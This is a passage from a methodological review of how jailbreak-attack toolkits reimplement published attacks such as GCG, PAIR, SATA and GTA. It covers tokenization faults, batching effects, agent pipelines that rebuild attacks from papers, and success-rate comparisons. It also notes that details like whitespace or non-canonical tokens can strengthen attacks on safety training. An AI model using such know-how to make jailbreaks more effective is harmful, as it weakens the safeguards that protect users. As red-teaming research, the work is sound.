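An unfaithful reimplementation can therefore overstate an attack as well as understate it. If researchers use the stronger SATA-MLM as a baseline, a new attack with an ASR of 80% looks worse than SATA, although it beats the published 68%. Defenses also face a harder test than the original attack. That may help someone looking for weaknesses, but it was an improved version that achieved the 88%. A toolkit could offer both versions by making the extra retries and the new masking rule optional, and leaving them off when it reproduces the paper.

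## Chat templates, tokenizers and batched generation

All the attacks in a toolkit use the same few functions to format a prompt, split it into tokens, run the target model and collect the reply, so a mistake in these functions can affect every attack. Papers that introduce attacks rarely describe these steps. A programmer can therefore implement an attack exactly as its paper describes and still test it on badly formatted prompts.

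A fault in a toolkit's shared code doesn't change every attack's success rate by the same amount. GCG fits its suffix to an exact sequence of tokens, so a shift of one token may make it fail. PAIR's prompts are ordinary sentences and should survive small changes in formatting. The fault can therefore change the ranking of attacks, and rerunning the comparison in the same toolkit would repeat the error.

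### From messages to tokens

Language models work with numbers, so the tokenizer replaces each token with a number called its token ID. Developers train chat models on conversations written as one long text, with markers at the start and end of each turn to separate the user's words from the model's. The *chat template* is the rule that puts messages into this format.

Commercial services apply the template and the tokenizer on their own servers, so users send only messages. With an open model, the toolkit has to do both. *AdversariaLLM* reports errors at this stage in some of the models that Hugging Face, a widely used library, provides. The table lists them with the effects one would expect:

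| Fault | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| Template differs from the developer's own | The target sees a format it wasn't trained on, which may weaken or strengthen its refusals |
| Wrong or missing end-of-turn token | The reply may run on past its natural end, and the judge then scores the extra text |
| Wrong padding token | The model may read filler as part of the prompt |
| Wrong context length (the most tokens the model can take in) | The program may cut text from long prompts, such as those of multi-turn attacks |
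| Template inserts today's date | The same test uses a different prompt on another day |

The date is easy to miss because it appears in neither the attack's code nor its settings. To make such changes visible, the AdversariaLLM toolkit saves every token ID it sends to the model, including those from the template and system prompt.

Correcting a chat template doesn't always raise ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 HarmBench requests, and ASR was 85% with Hugging Face's default template and 77% with the one Meta recommends. With only 100 requests, the difference could be due to chance.

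A single space had a much larger effect. On Llama 2 7B Chat, Beyer and colleagues found ASRs of 91% and 63% for two setups that differed only in a whitespace token. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows it, so a word has different token IDs with and without the space. If the space is in the wrong place, GCG may optimize its suffix for an opening that the model would almost never write.

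### Unreachable token sequences

GCG changes token IDs directly, but an attacker who uses a chat service can only send text. Some token sequences are *unreachable*, meaning that no text will produce them, because different sequences can spell the same text and the tokenizer always produces the same one. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) calls the sequence the tokenizer produces canonical and the alternatives non-canonical.

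As an invented, harmless example, suppose a request ends with the word "sun" and the vocabulary contains the tokens "sun", "flower", "sunflower" and " garden":

1. The optimizer tries a suffix made of the tokens "flower" and " garden". It computes a low loss for the sequence "sun", "flower", " garden".
2. The program turns the token IDs into text, which reads "sunflower garden".
3. The target's tokenizer splits this text again. It has a single token for "sunflower", so it returns "sunflower" and " garden".
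4. The model receives two tokens where the optimizer had tested three. Nobody has computed the loss of this new sequence, and it may be much higher.

A space between the request and the suffix would prevent this merge but could cause another, because a separate space token may merge with the word after it. Merges can also happen where the suffix meets the template's closing marker.

Toolkits guard against this with a filter that turns tokens into text and back, then rejects any candidate that changes. According to *AdversariaLLM*, earlier implementations, including HarmBench and the original GCG code, apply the filter to the suffix alone. AdversariaLLM applies it to the whole conversation. In the example, only the second check finds the problem:

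| What the filter checks | Tokens before | Tokens after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix alone | "flower", " garden" | "flower", " garden" | Accepted |
| Whole conversation | "sun", "flower", " garden" | "sunflower", " garden" | Rejected |

The suffix-only check catches merges inside the suffix. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) gives an example in which an optimizer finds the tokens "abc" and "def", but the tokenizer always splits the joined text into "abcd" and "ef". The paper's attack avoids this problem by re-tokenizing each string before sending it, with no noticeable effect on its success rate. Attack developers therefore knew about re-tokenization well before AdversariaLLM, whose main addition is the check across boundaries.

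An unreachable sequence can bias the ASR in either direction. If a toolkit passes token IDs directly to the target, it may count successes that no user could achieve. Non-canonical tokens can be the reason an attack works, and some researchers search for them to get around a model's safety training. If the toolkit sends text instead, part of the search is wasted on prompts whose tokens change before they reach the target, which will probably lower the ASR.

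### How often the filters disagree

*AdversariaLLM* compares its filter with nanoGCG's on 750,000 prompt candidates from 3,000 GCG runs. The new filter rejected 56.4% of them and nanoGCG's rejected 54.7%. The paper rounds this difference of 1.7 percentage points to 2% more illegal sequences. If the new filter rejects everything nanoGCG's does, about 4% of the candidates that passed nanoGCG's filter were unreachable. In some cases the share reached 15%.

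The stricter filter affected 94% of the runs. A high share is expected even with a difference of only 1.7 points, because each run contributed 250 candidates on average. If every candidate independently had a 1.7% chance of being an extra rejection, about 99% of runs would contain at least one. The problem is therefore widespread, but it may not have changed the outcome of most runs. That depends on how often the search selected an unreachable candidate, and especially on how often the final suffix was unreachable.

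Having no filter would be a much bigger problem, since over half of the candidates failed even the older check. Ordinary text is far more stable. *Look It Up* (2026), a paper on hiding signals in model output, cites a study of text generated by Llama 2 7B in which fewer than 0.3% of tokens changed on re-tokenization, although 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one change. GCG's candidates fail more often because the search puts together tokens that rarely occur side by side.

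Papers don't always make clear which token filter they used. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) states that its GCG runs had no additional token filtering. This leaves unclear whether the implementation's default filter was on.

### The 28% gain

*AdversariaLLM* reports that its tokenization corrections together raised ASR by up to 28% on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithms. The corrections include the new filter, the placement of spaces and the end-of-turn tokens.

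The paper doesn't specify whether the 28% is relative or in percentage points. A starting ASR of 50% would rise to 64% if the gain is relative, or to 78% if it is in points. It is probably in points, because the paper also uses "2% more" filtered sequences to mean a difference in points, and the earlier work by Beyer and colleagues, which has the same first author, calls the gap between 71% and 85% a 14% difference. The whitespace test in that earlier work also found a gap of exactly 28 points on Llama 2 7B Chat.

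*AdversariaLLM* plots results for GCG attacks on the same Llama 2 model, using HarmBench's requests without the copyright category. Because the numbers match, the space could account for most of the gain, but the paper doesn't separate the effects of the corrections. If the space does account for most of it, the boundary check, the more novel fix, may add little to the ASR.

The plotted ASR is also cumulative. The program sends the current prompt to the target at every optimization step, and a request counts as a success once any of these prompts has worked. Many GCG papers test only the final suffix, which gives a lower ASR, so the 28 points can't be added directly to an older result.

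### Batched generation

Toolkits usually process prompts in batches because running them one at a time leaves much of the GPU idle. They extend the shorter prompts in a batch with padding tokens, which the model should ignore. Under greedy decoding, a prompt should get the same reply in a batch as on its own.

In practice, a model's replies often differ with batch size. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions and therefore the last digits. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model generates, and the rest of the reply may then differ too. But *AdversariaLLM* found differences too large for rounding to explain when prompts of unequal length went through Hugging Face's standard generation function, so the AdversariaLLM developers wrote a replacement.

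On Llama 3.1 8B, the new function's output matched the single-prompt reference 71% of the time, compared with 19% for the standard one. The paper also measures how many tokens, on average, a batched reply shares with the reference before the two diverge:

| Model | Standard function | AdversariaLLM's function |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 23.05 | 40.95 |
| Zephyr 7B R2D2 | 0.45 | 109.95 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 54.50 | 45.55 |
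| Qwen2 7B | 23.70 | 30.15 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.30 | 52.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.50 | 52.85 |

Five of the six models improved and Phi-3 Mini got slightly worse. Zephyr 7B R2D2, which was trained to resist GCG, usually diverged at the first token with the standard function.

The size of the improvement is less certain. The paper gives an average factor of 2.12, but its averages of 22.10 and 55.60 tokens give about 2.5. The results for Llama 3.1 8B are also hard to reconcile. If 71% of replies had matched for the full 256 tokens, the average shared length would be at least 182 tokens, not 53. Many replies may have ended early, or the two figures may come from different tests.

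Different text doesn't necessarily change the ASR, because a reworded refusal still counts as a refusal. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested this on three small models. Under automatic scoring, the batch condition appeared to change 0.51% of the safety results. Manual review of 63 candidate changes confirmed only 17, which lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%. The others were mostly scoring errors, such as reworded refusals counted as changes. One person did the review, so the corrected rate is approximate.

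Kadadekar also tested 15 models and found rates from zero to 2.39%. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81, so the two would partly cancel out in an average ASR. These tests used fixed prompts. A search attack could be more sensitive, because one changed reply can alter the judge's score and every later prompt.

Software can remove this variation. Kadadekar used vLLM, a popular program for running language models, to rerun 55 cases whose results had changed before. The result changed in 22 cases with the standard settings and in none with vLLM's batch-invariant option. *CoRun* (2026) describes another method and tests it with 32 prompts on each of three models. Every prompt produced the same tokens with the same probabilities whether run alone or in a batch of 32. The replies were at most eight tokens long, but identical probabilities are stronger evidence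 than identical text alone.

The choice of program for running the model can matter more than the batch size. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a study by Pape and colleagues in which switching programs changed a jailbreak's ASR by 8.9 points, with the same weights, prompts and hardware. Rounding and default settings were two of the causes. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) notes, for example, that some programs add a start token to the prompt by default without notifying the user. If the chat template has already added one, the model receives two.

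### Confirmation and older results

Other groups have confirmed that re-tokenization changes some sequences, batching changes some replies, and hidden defaults can shift the ASR. But no one appears to have independently replicated *AdversariaLLM*'s filter comparison or its 28% gain. *AdversariaLLM* was still in its first version in February 2026, and the maintainers of the toolkits it criticizes do not appear to have replied publicly.

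The corrections matter most for older GCG results on Llama 2. A 28-point effect would exceed the 21.5-point gap between the original paper's 56% and HarmBench's 34.5%. Nobody has rerun both tests with corrected code to check whether formatting caused the gap, but the effect it could have had makes these results weak evidence about how well Llama 2, or a defense built on it, resists GCG.

A toolkit that corrects a template or tokenization fault can also fail to reproduce a published ASR, because the original test contained that fault. To check the attack code, the toolkit's developers have to run it once with the original template and tokenization, including any faults. They can then use the corrected versions for new experiments.

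If the researchers saved an old suffix's token IDs, a program can check whether the suffix is reachable without running the model. It converts the full conversation to text, tokenizes it again and compares the IDs. Correcting a wrong template or a misplaced space takes more work, because GCG has to run again from the start, as it does after a change of system prompt.

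## Rebuilding an attack from its paper

An attack paper explains the main idea and often prints the prompts, but many small implementation decisions may appear only in the code. Eight of the 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry had no usable original code, and anyone who rebuilds such an attack has to guess what the paper leaves out.

### What attack papers leave out

| Missing detail | What the programmer has to guess | What a wrong guess can do |
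|---|---|---|
| Default values | Temperature, number of attempts, helper models | Make the search shorter or less varied |
| Retry rules | Whether to repeat a call after an unusable reply | Turn formatting errors into failed attacks |
| Output format | The markers or fields that a reply must contain | Stop the program from finding the text it needs |
| Message formatting | Which instructions go into the system prompt | Change how closely a model follows them |
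| Length limits | The longest reply each model may write | Cut off a rewritten prompt or an answer |

Small omissions matter more in attacks that make many model calls. Suppose each call to a helper model gives a usable reply with probability *f*, the attack needs *k* such replies in a row, and it succeeds with probability *s* if it gets them all. If the program gives up after any unusable reply,

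$$\mathrm{ASR}=s\,f^{\,k}$$

With up to *m* retries per call, this becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR}=s\,\big(1-(1-f)^{m+1}\big)^{k}$$

As an invented example, take *s* = 80% and *f* = 90%. Without retries, an attack with one helper call scores 72%, and an attack with eight scores only 34%. With three retries per call, both score almost exactly 80%. If a paper used these retries but didn't mention them, a reimplementation without them would score 8 points lower in the first case and 46 points lower in the second.

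Language models rarely notice such gaps without help. For *IdeaAMBIG*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 163 real gaps in method descriptions from reproducibility reports and GitHub issues, and added 497 artificial ones. The best of 13 models found 9.6% of the real gaps from the description alone. When the gap was pointed out, the success rate for proposing a suitable clarification was 80.6%. A checklist of common omissions might therefore help a coding agent considerably by showing it where to look for gaps.

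An agent that doesn't notice a gap in the paper will still write code for the missing part. *PaperCompiler* (2026), which describes a system for turning papers into code, acknowledges that the underlying model may fill gaps from its own knowledge. For a well-known attack, that knowledge could include the original code, so a successful rebuild "from the paper alone" can make the paper look more complete than it is.

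### Planner, coder and auditor

Fang and colleagues divided the work in Jailbreak Foundry among three language-model agents:

- The planner reads the whole paper, including the appendices, and the original repository if there is one. It writes a specification, called the plan, with the exact prompts, the parameters and their defaults, the order of steps and the stopping conditions.
- The coder writes the attack module from the plan and may consult the original repository. Its instructions forbid reading the paper or other attacks in the library. It also runs the module on at least one request to catch crashes.
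- The auditor compares the code with the plan line by line, without running it. It accepts the module only if every required part is present and no undocumented addition changes the attack's behavior.

If the auditor rejects a module, the coder gets a list of corrections and tries again. In later rounds, the auditor also rechecks 20% to 30% of the parts it already approved, in case a correction broke them. If the auditor still rejects the module after a fixed number of rounds, the module goes on to testing anyway.

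Eleven of the 30 attacks took five rounds, the most in the results. Fang and colleagues describe the count as the rounds needed for acceptance, but the number of attacks at the maximum suggests that some stopped because they hit a round limit.

Building an attack took 28 minutes on average, most of it spent on the coder's test runs. In a sample of 12 attacks, the agents used an average of 3.9 million tokens per attack, 3.2 million of which came from a cache and so cost less.

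### When the plan is wrong

When its sources disagree, the auditor follows the plan first, then the library's contract for attack modules. The original repository ranks third, and the auditor consults it only where the plan leaves something open. This order settles disputes quickly and stops the auditor from inventing requirements.

It also lets planning errors through. Suppose a paper describes a search that keeps the ten best prompts, but the planner writes "five". The coder implements five, and the auditor finds five in both the plan and the code. The auditor's instructions forbid it to read the paper or to report code that matches the plan and the contract but differs from the paper. The module can then score "100% fidelity", which means only that it matches the plan.

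The original repository might expose the mistake, because the same instructions also describe it as the gold standard and require the auditor to check the code against it. The two instructions conflict, so the outcome depends on which one the model follows. If an attack has no original code, the only remaining safeguard is the 10-point ASR check, which would miss a planning error that lowers the ASR by 6 points or one that raises it.

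Auditors also miss visible errors. In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) tested 22 language models on 92 real mismatches between papers and their code. The best two models found 46.7% of them, and models had particular trouble with details that the paper omitted. Jailbreak Foundry's auditor has an easier task, since it compares a structured plan with a fairly short module, while the median codebase in *SciCoQA* had about 39,000 tokens. Still, an audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that there are none.

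SciCoQA also shows that the original code doesn't always match the paper. In 55% of its real mismatches, the code did something different from what the paper described. SciCoQA collects known mismatches, so this figure doesn't show how common they are. But when the paper and code differ, a programmer who follows the paper will build a different attack from one who follows the code, and either version may have produced the published ASR.

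### What the original code adds

The two SATA attacks were part of a larger experiment in which Fang and colleagues built five attacks with and without each attack's original repository. The agents could read the repository but didn't run it. The average ASR was 66.5% from the paper alone and 86.3% with the code, compared with 77.0% in the original papers.

The table gives the results for each attack. The paper-only figures for ABJ, EquaCode and GTA are the ASR with code minus the reported gain.

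| Attack | Published ASR | Paper alone | With original code | Gain from code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABJ, which presents the request as an analysis task | 82.1% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 5.2 |
| EquaCode, which uses equations and code | 87.1% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 5.3 |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 10.1 |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 53.2% | 88.0% | 34.8 |
| GTA, which plays out game-theory scenarios over several turns | 100.0% | 51.4% | 100.0% | 48.6 |

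The gains for ABJ and EquaCode are small enough to be chance, but the gain for GTA, the largest of the 30 modules at 1,385 lines, is not. Fang and colleagues conclude that repositories mainly specify low-level details and rarely add a new mechanism. For example, the original code supplied longer descriptions of the role the model should play and strict markers around the expected output. This fits the way errors compound over repeated calls, since a minor formatting fault can ruin a long attack but barely affect a short one.

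The original code clearly made the attacks stronger, but it improved outcome fidelity for only one of the five, GTA. For the other four, the version built from the paper alone was closer to the published ASR, differing from it by about 6 points on average, compared with about 13 for the version built with the code.

The stronger versions could still be faithful copies if the original programs would also score above their published figures today, perhaps because the target model has changed. Fang and colleagues could have tested this by running the original code under the same settings, but they didn't.

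The five attacks are not a random sample either, because Fang and colleagues chose them partly for having the largest gains over the published results. That choice alone makes the versions built with code likely to exceed the published average, and it may exaggerate the value of repositories. The eight attacks with no usable repository averaged only 4.5 points below their published figures, after extra repairs to two of them. Those were different attacks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many papers contain enough detail for a reasonable rebuild.

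### Repairing the weakest results

Six attacks scored far enough below their published ASR to trigger what Fang and colleagues call an enhanced refinement pass. Before changing anything, a longer-running coding agent compared the module with the plan and any original code and listed the differences most likely to explain the low ASR. It then corrected the module and, where necessary, its test script. The program reran the test and kept the new version if it scored at least as high as the old one.

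Five of the six attacks improved, and the average gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. The final ASRs in the main results table put the average gap for the six attacks marked as refined at −5.7 points. Two of them, SCP and TRIAL, had no usable original code. TRIAL still finished 2 points above its published figure, so at least some of the lost performance was recoverable without that code.

Part of the improvement would probably have occurred without repairs, because the pass selects attacks after a bad result. Suppose a module's true gap is −10 points and its results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. About half of its runs would trigger the pass, and those runs would have an average gap of −14. Running the same code again would bring the average back to −10, and keeping the better of the two results would raise it slightly more. Fang and colleagues could have separated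 the effect of the repairs from chance by rerunning the unrepaired modules.

ISA was the one attack that didn't improve. The agent could edit only the attack module and its test script, so it couldn't fix suspected causes in the library's shared code, such as message formatting. Fang and colleagues add that ISA is sensitive to the quality of its rewrites and to differences between model providers, which no edit to the module would fix.

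### Changing or removing an agent

Fang and colleagues also tested how much each agent contributes. The standard setup used Gemini 3 Pro as the planner, Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the coder and GPT-5.1 Codex as the auditor. They replaced each in turn with Kimi K2.5, an open model, and then ran the system without a planner or without an auditor. They tested each variation on three attacks: GTA, ReNeLLM, and PUZZLED, which hides words of the request in puzzles.

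| Version | GTA | ReNeLLM | PUZZLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published ASR | 100.0% | 58.9% | 86.7% |
| Standard setup | 100.0% | 72.4% | 79.2% |
| Kimi as planner | 46.0% | 54.0% | 82.0% |
| Kimi as coder | 98.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| Kimi as auditor | 98.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| No planner | 94.0% | 58.0% | 72.0% |
| No auditor | 98.0% | 56.0% | 74.0% |

On GTA, a weak planner did much worse than no planner, 46% against 94%. The order of authority could explain this, because the coder has to follow even a poor plan and the auditor enforces it, although both have access to better information in the repository. The 46% is close to the 51.4% that GTA scored when the agents had no original code, so the poor plan seems to have canceled most of the benefit of having the code.

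The result may not hold for other attacks. On ReNeLLM, the weak planner and no planner differed by only 4 points, and on PUZZLED the weak planner did 10 points better than no planner. The table also has just one result for each combination, and another plan by the same model might have avoided the mistake that ruined the GTA result.

Fang and colleagues treat a lower ASR as a worse result, which works for GTA because its published ASR is 100%. It doesn't work for ReNeLLM, where the standard setup overshot the published figure and every variation came closer to it. The version without a planner was less than a point away, probably because removing the planner happened to offset whatever made the standard version too strong, not because it made the code more faithful. The ablation therefore measures how the agents affect attack strength, but it is much weaker evidence about fidelity.

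### How agents do on other machine-learning papers

Agents have a much lower success rate on machine-learning papers in general. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, gave four agents 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference and asked them to reproduce one central result from each. The success rate of the best agent depended on what the authors had released:

| Released with the paper | Best agent's success rate |
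|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the best agents available in 2026 would probably do better. Each agent also tried each paper only once.

The agents usually stopped long before they ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their allowance on average. The most common mistake, made in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against numbers in the paper. In successful runs that required rebuilding a method, the agents typically checked the new component against a published number before starting the compute-intensive work.

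Jailbreak Foundry makes this kind of check only at the end, with the final ASR. Attack papers often contain numbers that would allow an earlier check. For example, someone rebuilding TAP could compare the average number of target queries, with and without the off-topic filter, against the published figures. A version could match the ASR by accident, but it would be less likely to match the ASR and both query averages.

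Results from other tests vary widely. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of automated research, cites a ceiling of 39% on 100 coding tasks from 36 language-processing papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 2026 event in which participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266, or 12%, as fully reproduced. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so a single failed rebuild is not good evidence against a paper.

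At the other extreme, *Replicating ML Papers with Agents* reports that 12 runs on four papers matched all 158 of their targets. The agents derived these targets from each paper's claims themselves, and different runs divided the same paper differently. Jailbreak Foundry has a similar weakness, because an agent writes the plan that later serves as the standard. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* describes a human attempt to reproduce 255 papers without the authors' code, which succeeded for 162 (64%).

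These rates are not directly comparable with Jailbreak Foundry's results, because each test defines success differently. Jailbreak attacks are also easier to rebuild than most machine-learning methods. They usually need no model training, many are a few hundred lines of code, and Jailbreak Foundry's library already handles model access and scoring. Agents may well be good at rebuilding prompt-based attacks but fail to rebuild the methods in most other papers.

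The agents may also fail on other kinds of attack. Fang and colleagues tested only text attacks that work without the target's gradients, so their results don't cover GCG or AutoDAN. For GCG, a programmer would also have to recover the token filter and the placement of spaces. Fang and colleagues list gradient access as future work, and the library would need new interfaces before their agents could attempt a gradient-based attack.

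## How toolkits have checked their attacks against the originals

Toolkit developers have supported their reimplementations with five kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Statement that the developers used the source papers' settings | What they meant to build | Any mistake in building it |
| List of departures from the originals | Which results may differ, and why | The size of each effect, and changes nobody noticed |
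| Side-by-side table of original and re-coded results | Large differences in strength | Whether the code or the test caused them |
| Rerun in matched settings | Differences in strength with most of the test held fixed | Errors that cancel out or that an easy target hides |
| Comparison of execution traces | Differences in steps, prompts and stopping points | Branches that the chosen requests never reach |

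### Statements and lists of changes

Zhou and colleagues write that the hyperparameters of EasyJailbreak's attacks follow the source papers. Users can learn from this what the developers intended, but not whether the code has bugs. Their results compare the attacks with one another under a single judge.

The toolkit's own figures also vary. The project site for EasyJailbreak has a results table that disagrees with the one in the paper:

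| Attack and target model | ASR in the paper | ASR on the project site |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer, GPT-3.5 | 35% | 86% |
| GPTFuzzer, Llama 2 7B | 31% | 46% |
| PAIR, Llama 2 7B | 27% | 52% |
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 51% | 25% |
| Cipher, ChatGLM3 | 78% | 32% |
| GCG, Llama 2 7B | 46% | 46% |

The site doesn't explain the differences, and it gives no date, so it isn't clear which results are newer. Five attacks, including GCG and ReNeLLM, have the same ASR in both tables on every model. A new judge would probably have changed those scores too, so the differences more likely come from new runs or new code for the other attacks.

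The differences between EasyJailbreak's paper and its website are large enough to affect any comparison with the original attacks. AutoDAN's original attack success rate on Llama 2 7B was 61%. EasyJailbreak's version falls 10 points short of that in the paper's table and 36 points short in the website's. The two tables also rank PAIR and AutoDAN in opposite orders on that model.

Zhang and colleagues say they carefully handled model-specific tokenization problems in AISafetyLab's versions of attacks such as GCG. Their main experiment ran all 13 attacks on 50 HarmBench requests, with Vicuna 7B as the target and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They chose Vicuna because it is relatively weak, which leaves room for defenses to make a difference. But a weak target is a poor test of the attack code, so AutoDAN's 92% success rate is little evidence that its reimplementation is faithful.

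A list of departures from the originals is more useful. Mazeika and colleagues provided one for HarmBench that covers its replacement helper models, its adaptations of older methods and its reduced version of PAP. However, a list does not show how much each change matters, and it may leave a result unexplained, such as AutoDAN's near-zero ASR on Llama 2 7B.

### Side-by-side tables and saved prompts

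Side-by-side tables comparing reimplemented attacks with the originals predate jailbreak toolkits. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) presented a library of 16 attacks on earlier language models such as BERT. These attacks typically change a few words or letters in a text so that a classifier mislabels it. The library builds each attack from a goal function, constraints, a transformation and a search method, much like EasyJailbreak's four components. An appendix lists the results of the reimplemented attacks beside those of the originals.

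Such a table exposes large errors and shows readers how close the results are. It is easier to interpret for classifiers than for chatbots, because a program can check whether a classifier's label has changed, but somebody has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

The TextAttack documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly with one another. The original papers set different limits on how far an attack may alter the text, so a higher success rate may come from a better search, a better way of changing words, or looser limits. Looser limits explain why TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, had reported more successes than an older genetic attack. A toolkit that copies both attacks faithfully also copies their unequal limits, so it may need different settings to compare them fairly.

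JailbreakBench stores the prompts that its attacks produced, and Zhou and colleagues released their experimental outputs. Anyone can use these files to score the old responses with a new judge, or send the old prompts to the target again to see whether it has changed. If the saved prompts still work but a reimplementation's new prompts don't, the judge and the target are unlikely to be the cause of the difference.

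A saved prompt shows whether a toolkit has copied a fixed template exactly. It is less informative about a search attack, because two correct runs of PAIR will produce different prompts. Saved final prompts also leave out the failed attempts, scores and pruning decisions that led to them.

### Jailbreak Foundry's matched rerun

Papers often don't describe their settings fully enough for others to rerun an attack under the same conditions. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, a blog post by the testing software company Promptfoo, reports that the company's developers regularly fail to reproduce a published ASR until they reconstruct details the paper didn't disclose.

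Fang and colleagues attempted such a rerun for all 30 attacks in Jailbreak Foundry. They chose one representative setting per attack, normally the result for the most recent GPT model in the paper's main table. The target was GPT-4o for 19 attacks, GPT-4 for nine, GPT-4.1 for ISA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Mousetrap. Twenty-three attacks used AdvBench requests and seven used JailbreakBench. The table lists the results from the largest shortfall to the largest overshoot, with each gap calculated from the two ASRs:

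| Attack | Published ASR | Reproduced ASR | Gap (points) | Remarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 | Repaired |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 | Repaired |
| TrojFill | 97.0% | 87.5% | −9.5 | Repaired |
| MAJIC | 94.5% | 86.0% | −8.5 | |
| TAP | 94.0% | 86.0% | −8.0 | |
| PUZZLED | 86.7% | 79.2% | −7.5 | |
| AIM | 94.0% | 88.0% | −6.0 | Human judge replaced |
| HILL | 92.0% | 87.8% | −4.2 | Human judge replaced |
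| RTS-Attack | 96.2% | 92.0% | −4.2 | |
| Past Tense | 88.0% | 83.9% | −4.1 | Repaired |
| FlipAttack | 100.0% | 98.0% | −2.0 | |
| JAIL-CON-CIT | 92.0% | 90.6% | −1.4 | |
| JAIL-CON-CVT | 79.0% | 78.1% | −0.9 | |
| WordGame | 96.4% | 95.7% | −0.7 | |
| GTA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | |
| RA-SRI | 96.0% | 96.0% | 0.0 | |
| DeepInception | 41.6% | 42.0% | +0.4 | |
| Mousetrap | 87.0% | 87.5% | +0.5 | |
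| WordGame+ | 91.9% | 93.0% | +1.1 | |
| QueryAttack | 82.2% | 84.0% | +1.8 | |
| PAIR | 62.0% | 64.0% | +2.0 | |
| RA-DRI | 98.0% | 100.0% | +2.0 | |
| TRIAL | 73.0% | 75.0% | +2.0 | Repaired; human judge replaced |
| ABJ | 82.1% | 87.0% | +4.9 | |
| AIR | 95.0% | 100.0% | +5.0 | Repaired |
| EquaCode | 87.1% | 96.0% | +8.9 | |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 | |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 | |
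| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 | |
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 | |

"Repaired" means the attack went through the extra refinement pass after a low first result. AIM here stands for alphabet index mapping, an attack unrelated to the role-play template of the same name.

The gaps between the reproduced and published rates average +0.26 points and range from −16 to +20. Fang and colleagues say the reproductions usually match the published rates, which is fair if a match means being within 5 points. Of the 30 attacks, 18 were within 5 points, six were between 5 and 10 points away, and six were further off.

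Three gaps printed in the paper don't match the ASRs beside them. The paper gives +1.2 for QueryAttack, −2.2 for RTS-Attack and −6.3 for TrojFill, but subtracting the ASRs gives +1.8, −4.2 and −9.5. The errors are probably in the printed gaps, because the reported mean of +0.26 follows from the ASRs, while the printed gaps would give +0.41. The errors have little effect on the mean absolute gap, which is 5.7 points with the printed gaps and 5.9 with the recalculated ones.

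### Why the mean gap says little about individual attacks

The mean gap is simply the difference between two averages:

$$\bar{\Delta}=\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_{\text{reproduced}}-\overline{\mathrm{ASR}}_{\text{reported}}=84.27-84.01=+0.26$$

The mean gap of +0.26 can show that the toolkit doesn't make attacks systematically weaker or stronger, but not how closely each attack matches its original result. Shuffling the 30 reproduced ASRs among the attacks would leave both averages, and therefore the mean gap, unchanged. A user who wants to run SATA-MLM or ISA needs the gap for that attack.

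The gaps also differ between strong and weak attacks, averaging −3.2 points for the 15 attacks with a published ASR of at least 90% and +3.7 points for the other 15. This is partly because a reimplementation of an attack published at 96% can exceed that figure by at most 4 points but can fall short by far more. Chance also contributes, because unusually high published results tend to fall in a rerun and unusually low ones tend to rise.

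The mean gap of +0.26 points is an imprecise estimate. The gaps have a standard deviation of about 8 points, so if we treat the 30 attacks as a sample of published attacks, the 95% interval for the mean gap is roughly −3 to +3 points.

The mean absolute gap is a better summary, although it still combines coding errors with chance and changes in the test. Toolkit developers should publish it with the individual gaps and the number of requests used to measure each one.

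### Repairs, judges and sample size

The mean gap is close to zero partly because the refinement pass corrected large shortfalls but not large overshoots. The repairs moved the average gap of the six repaired attacks from −16.2 to −5.7 points. Without them, the mean gap for all 30 attacks would have been about −1.8 points. Four other attacks overshot by more than 10 points and received no comparable correction. If Fang and colleagues had also brought those four down to their published ASRs, the mean would have been about −1.9 points.

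Repairing only the modules that are weaker than the originals is a reasonable way to build a strong set of attacks, since a weak copy makes every target look safer. But a small average gap after these repairs shows only that the modules are rarely much weaker than the originals. It doesn't show that they behave the same way, because a change that made an attack stronger would not have been repaired.

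The published ASR also determined which attacks the workflow repaired, and then served as the standard for judging the repaired versions. An agent that knows a module scores too low can make it stronger through changes unrelated to the detail it missed from the original. The instructions for the pass reduce this risk by requiring the agent to follow the plan and any reference code. Even so, agreement for the six repaired attacks is weaker evidence than agreement on a first attempt. A test on requests or target models not used in the repair would have been more convincing.

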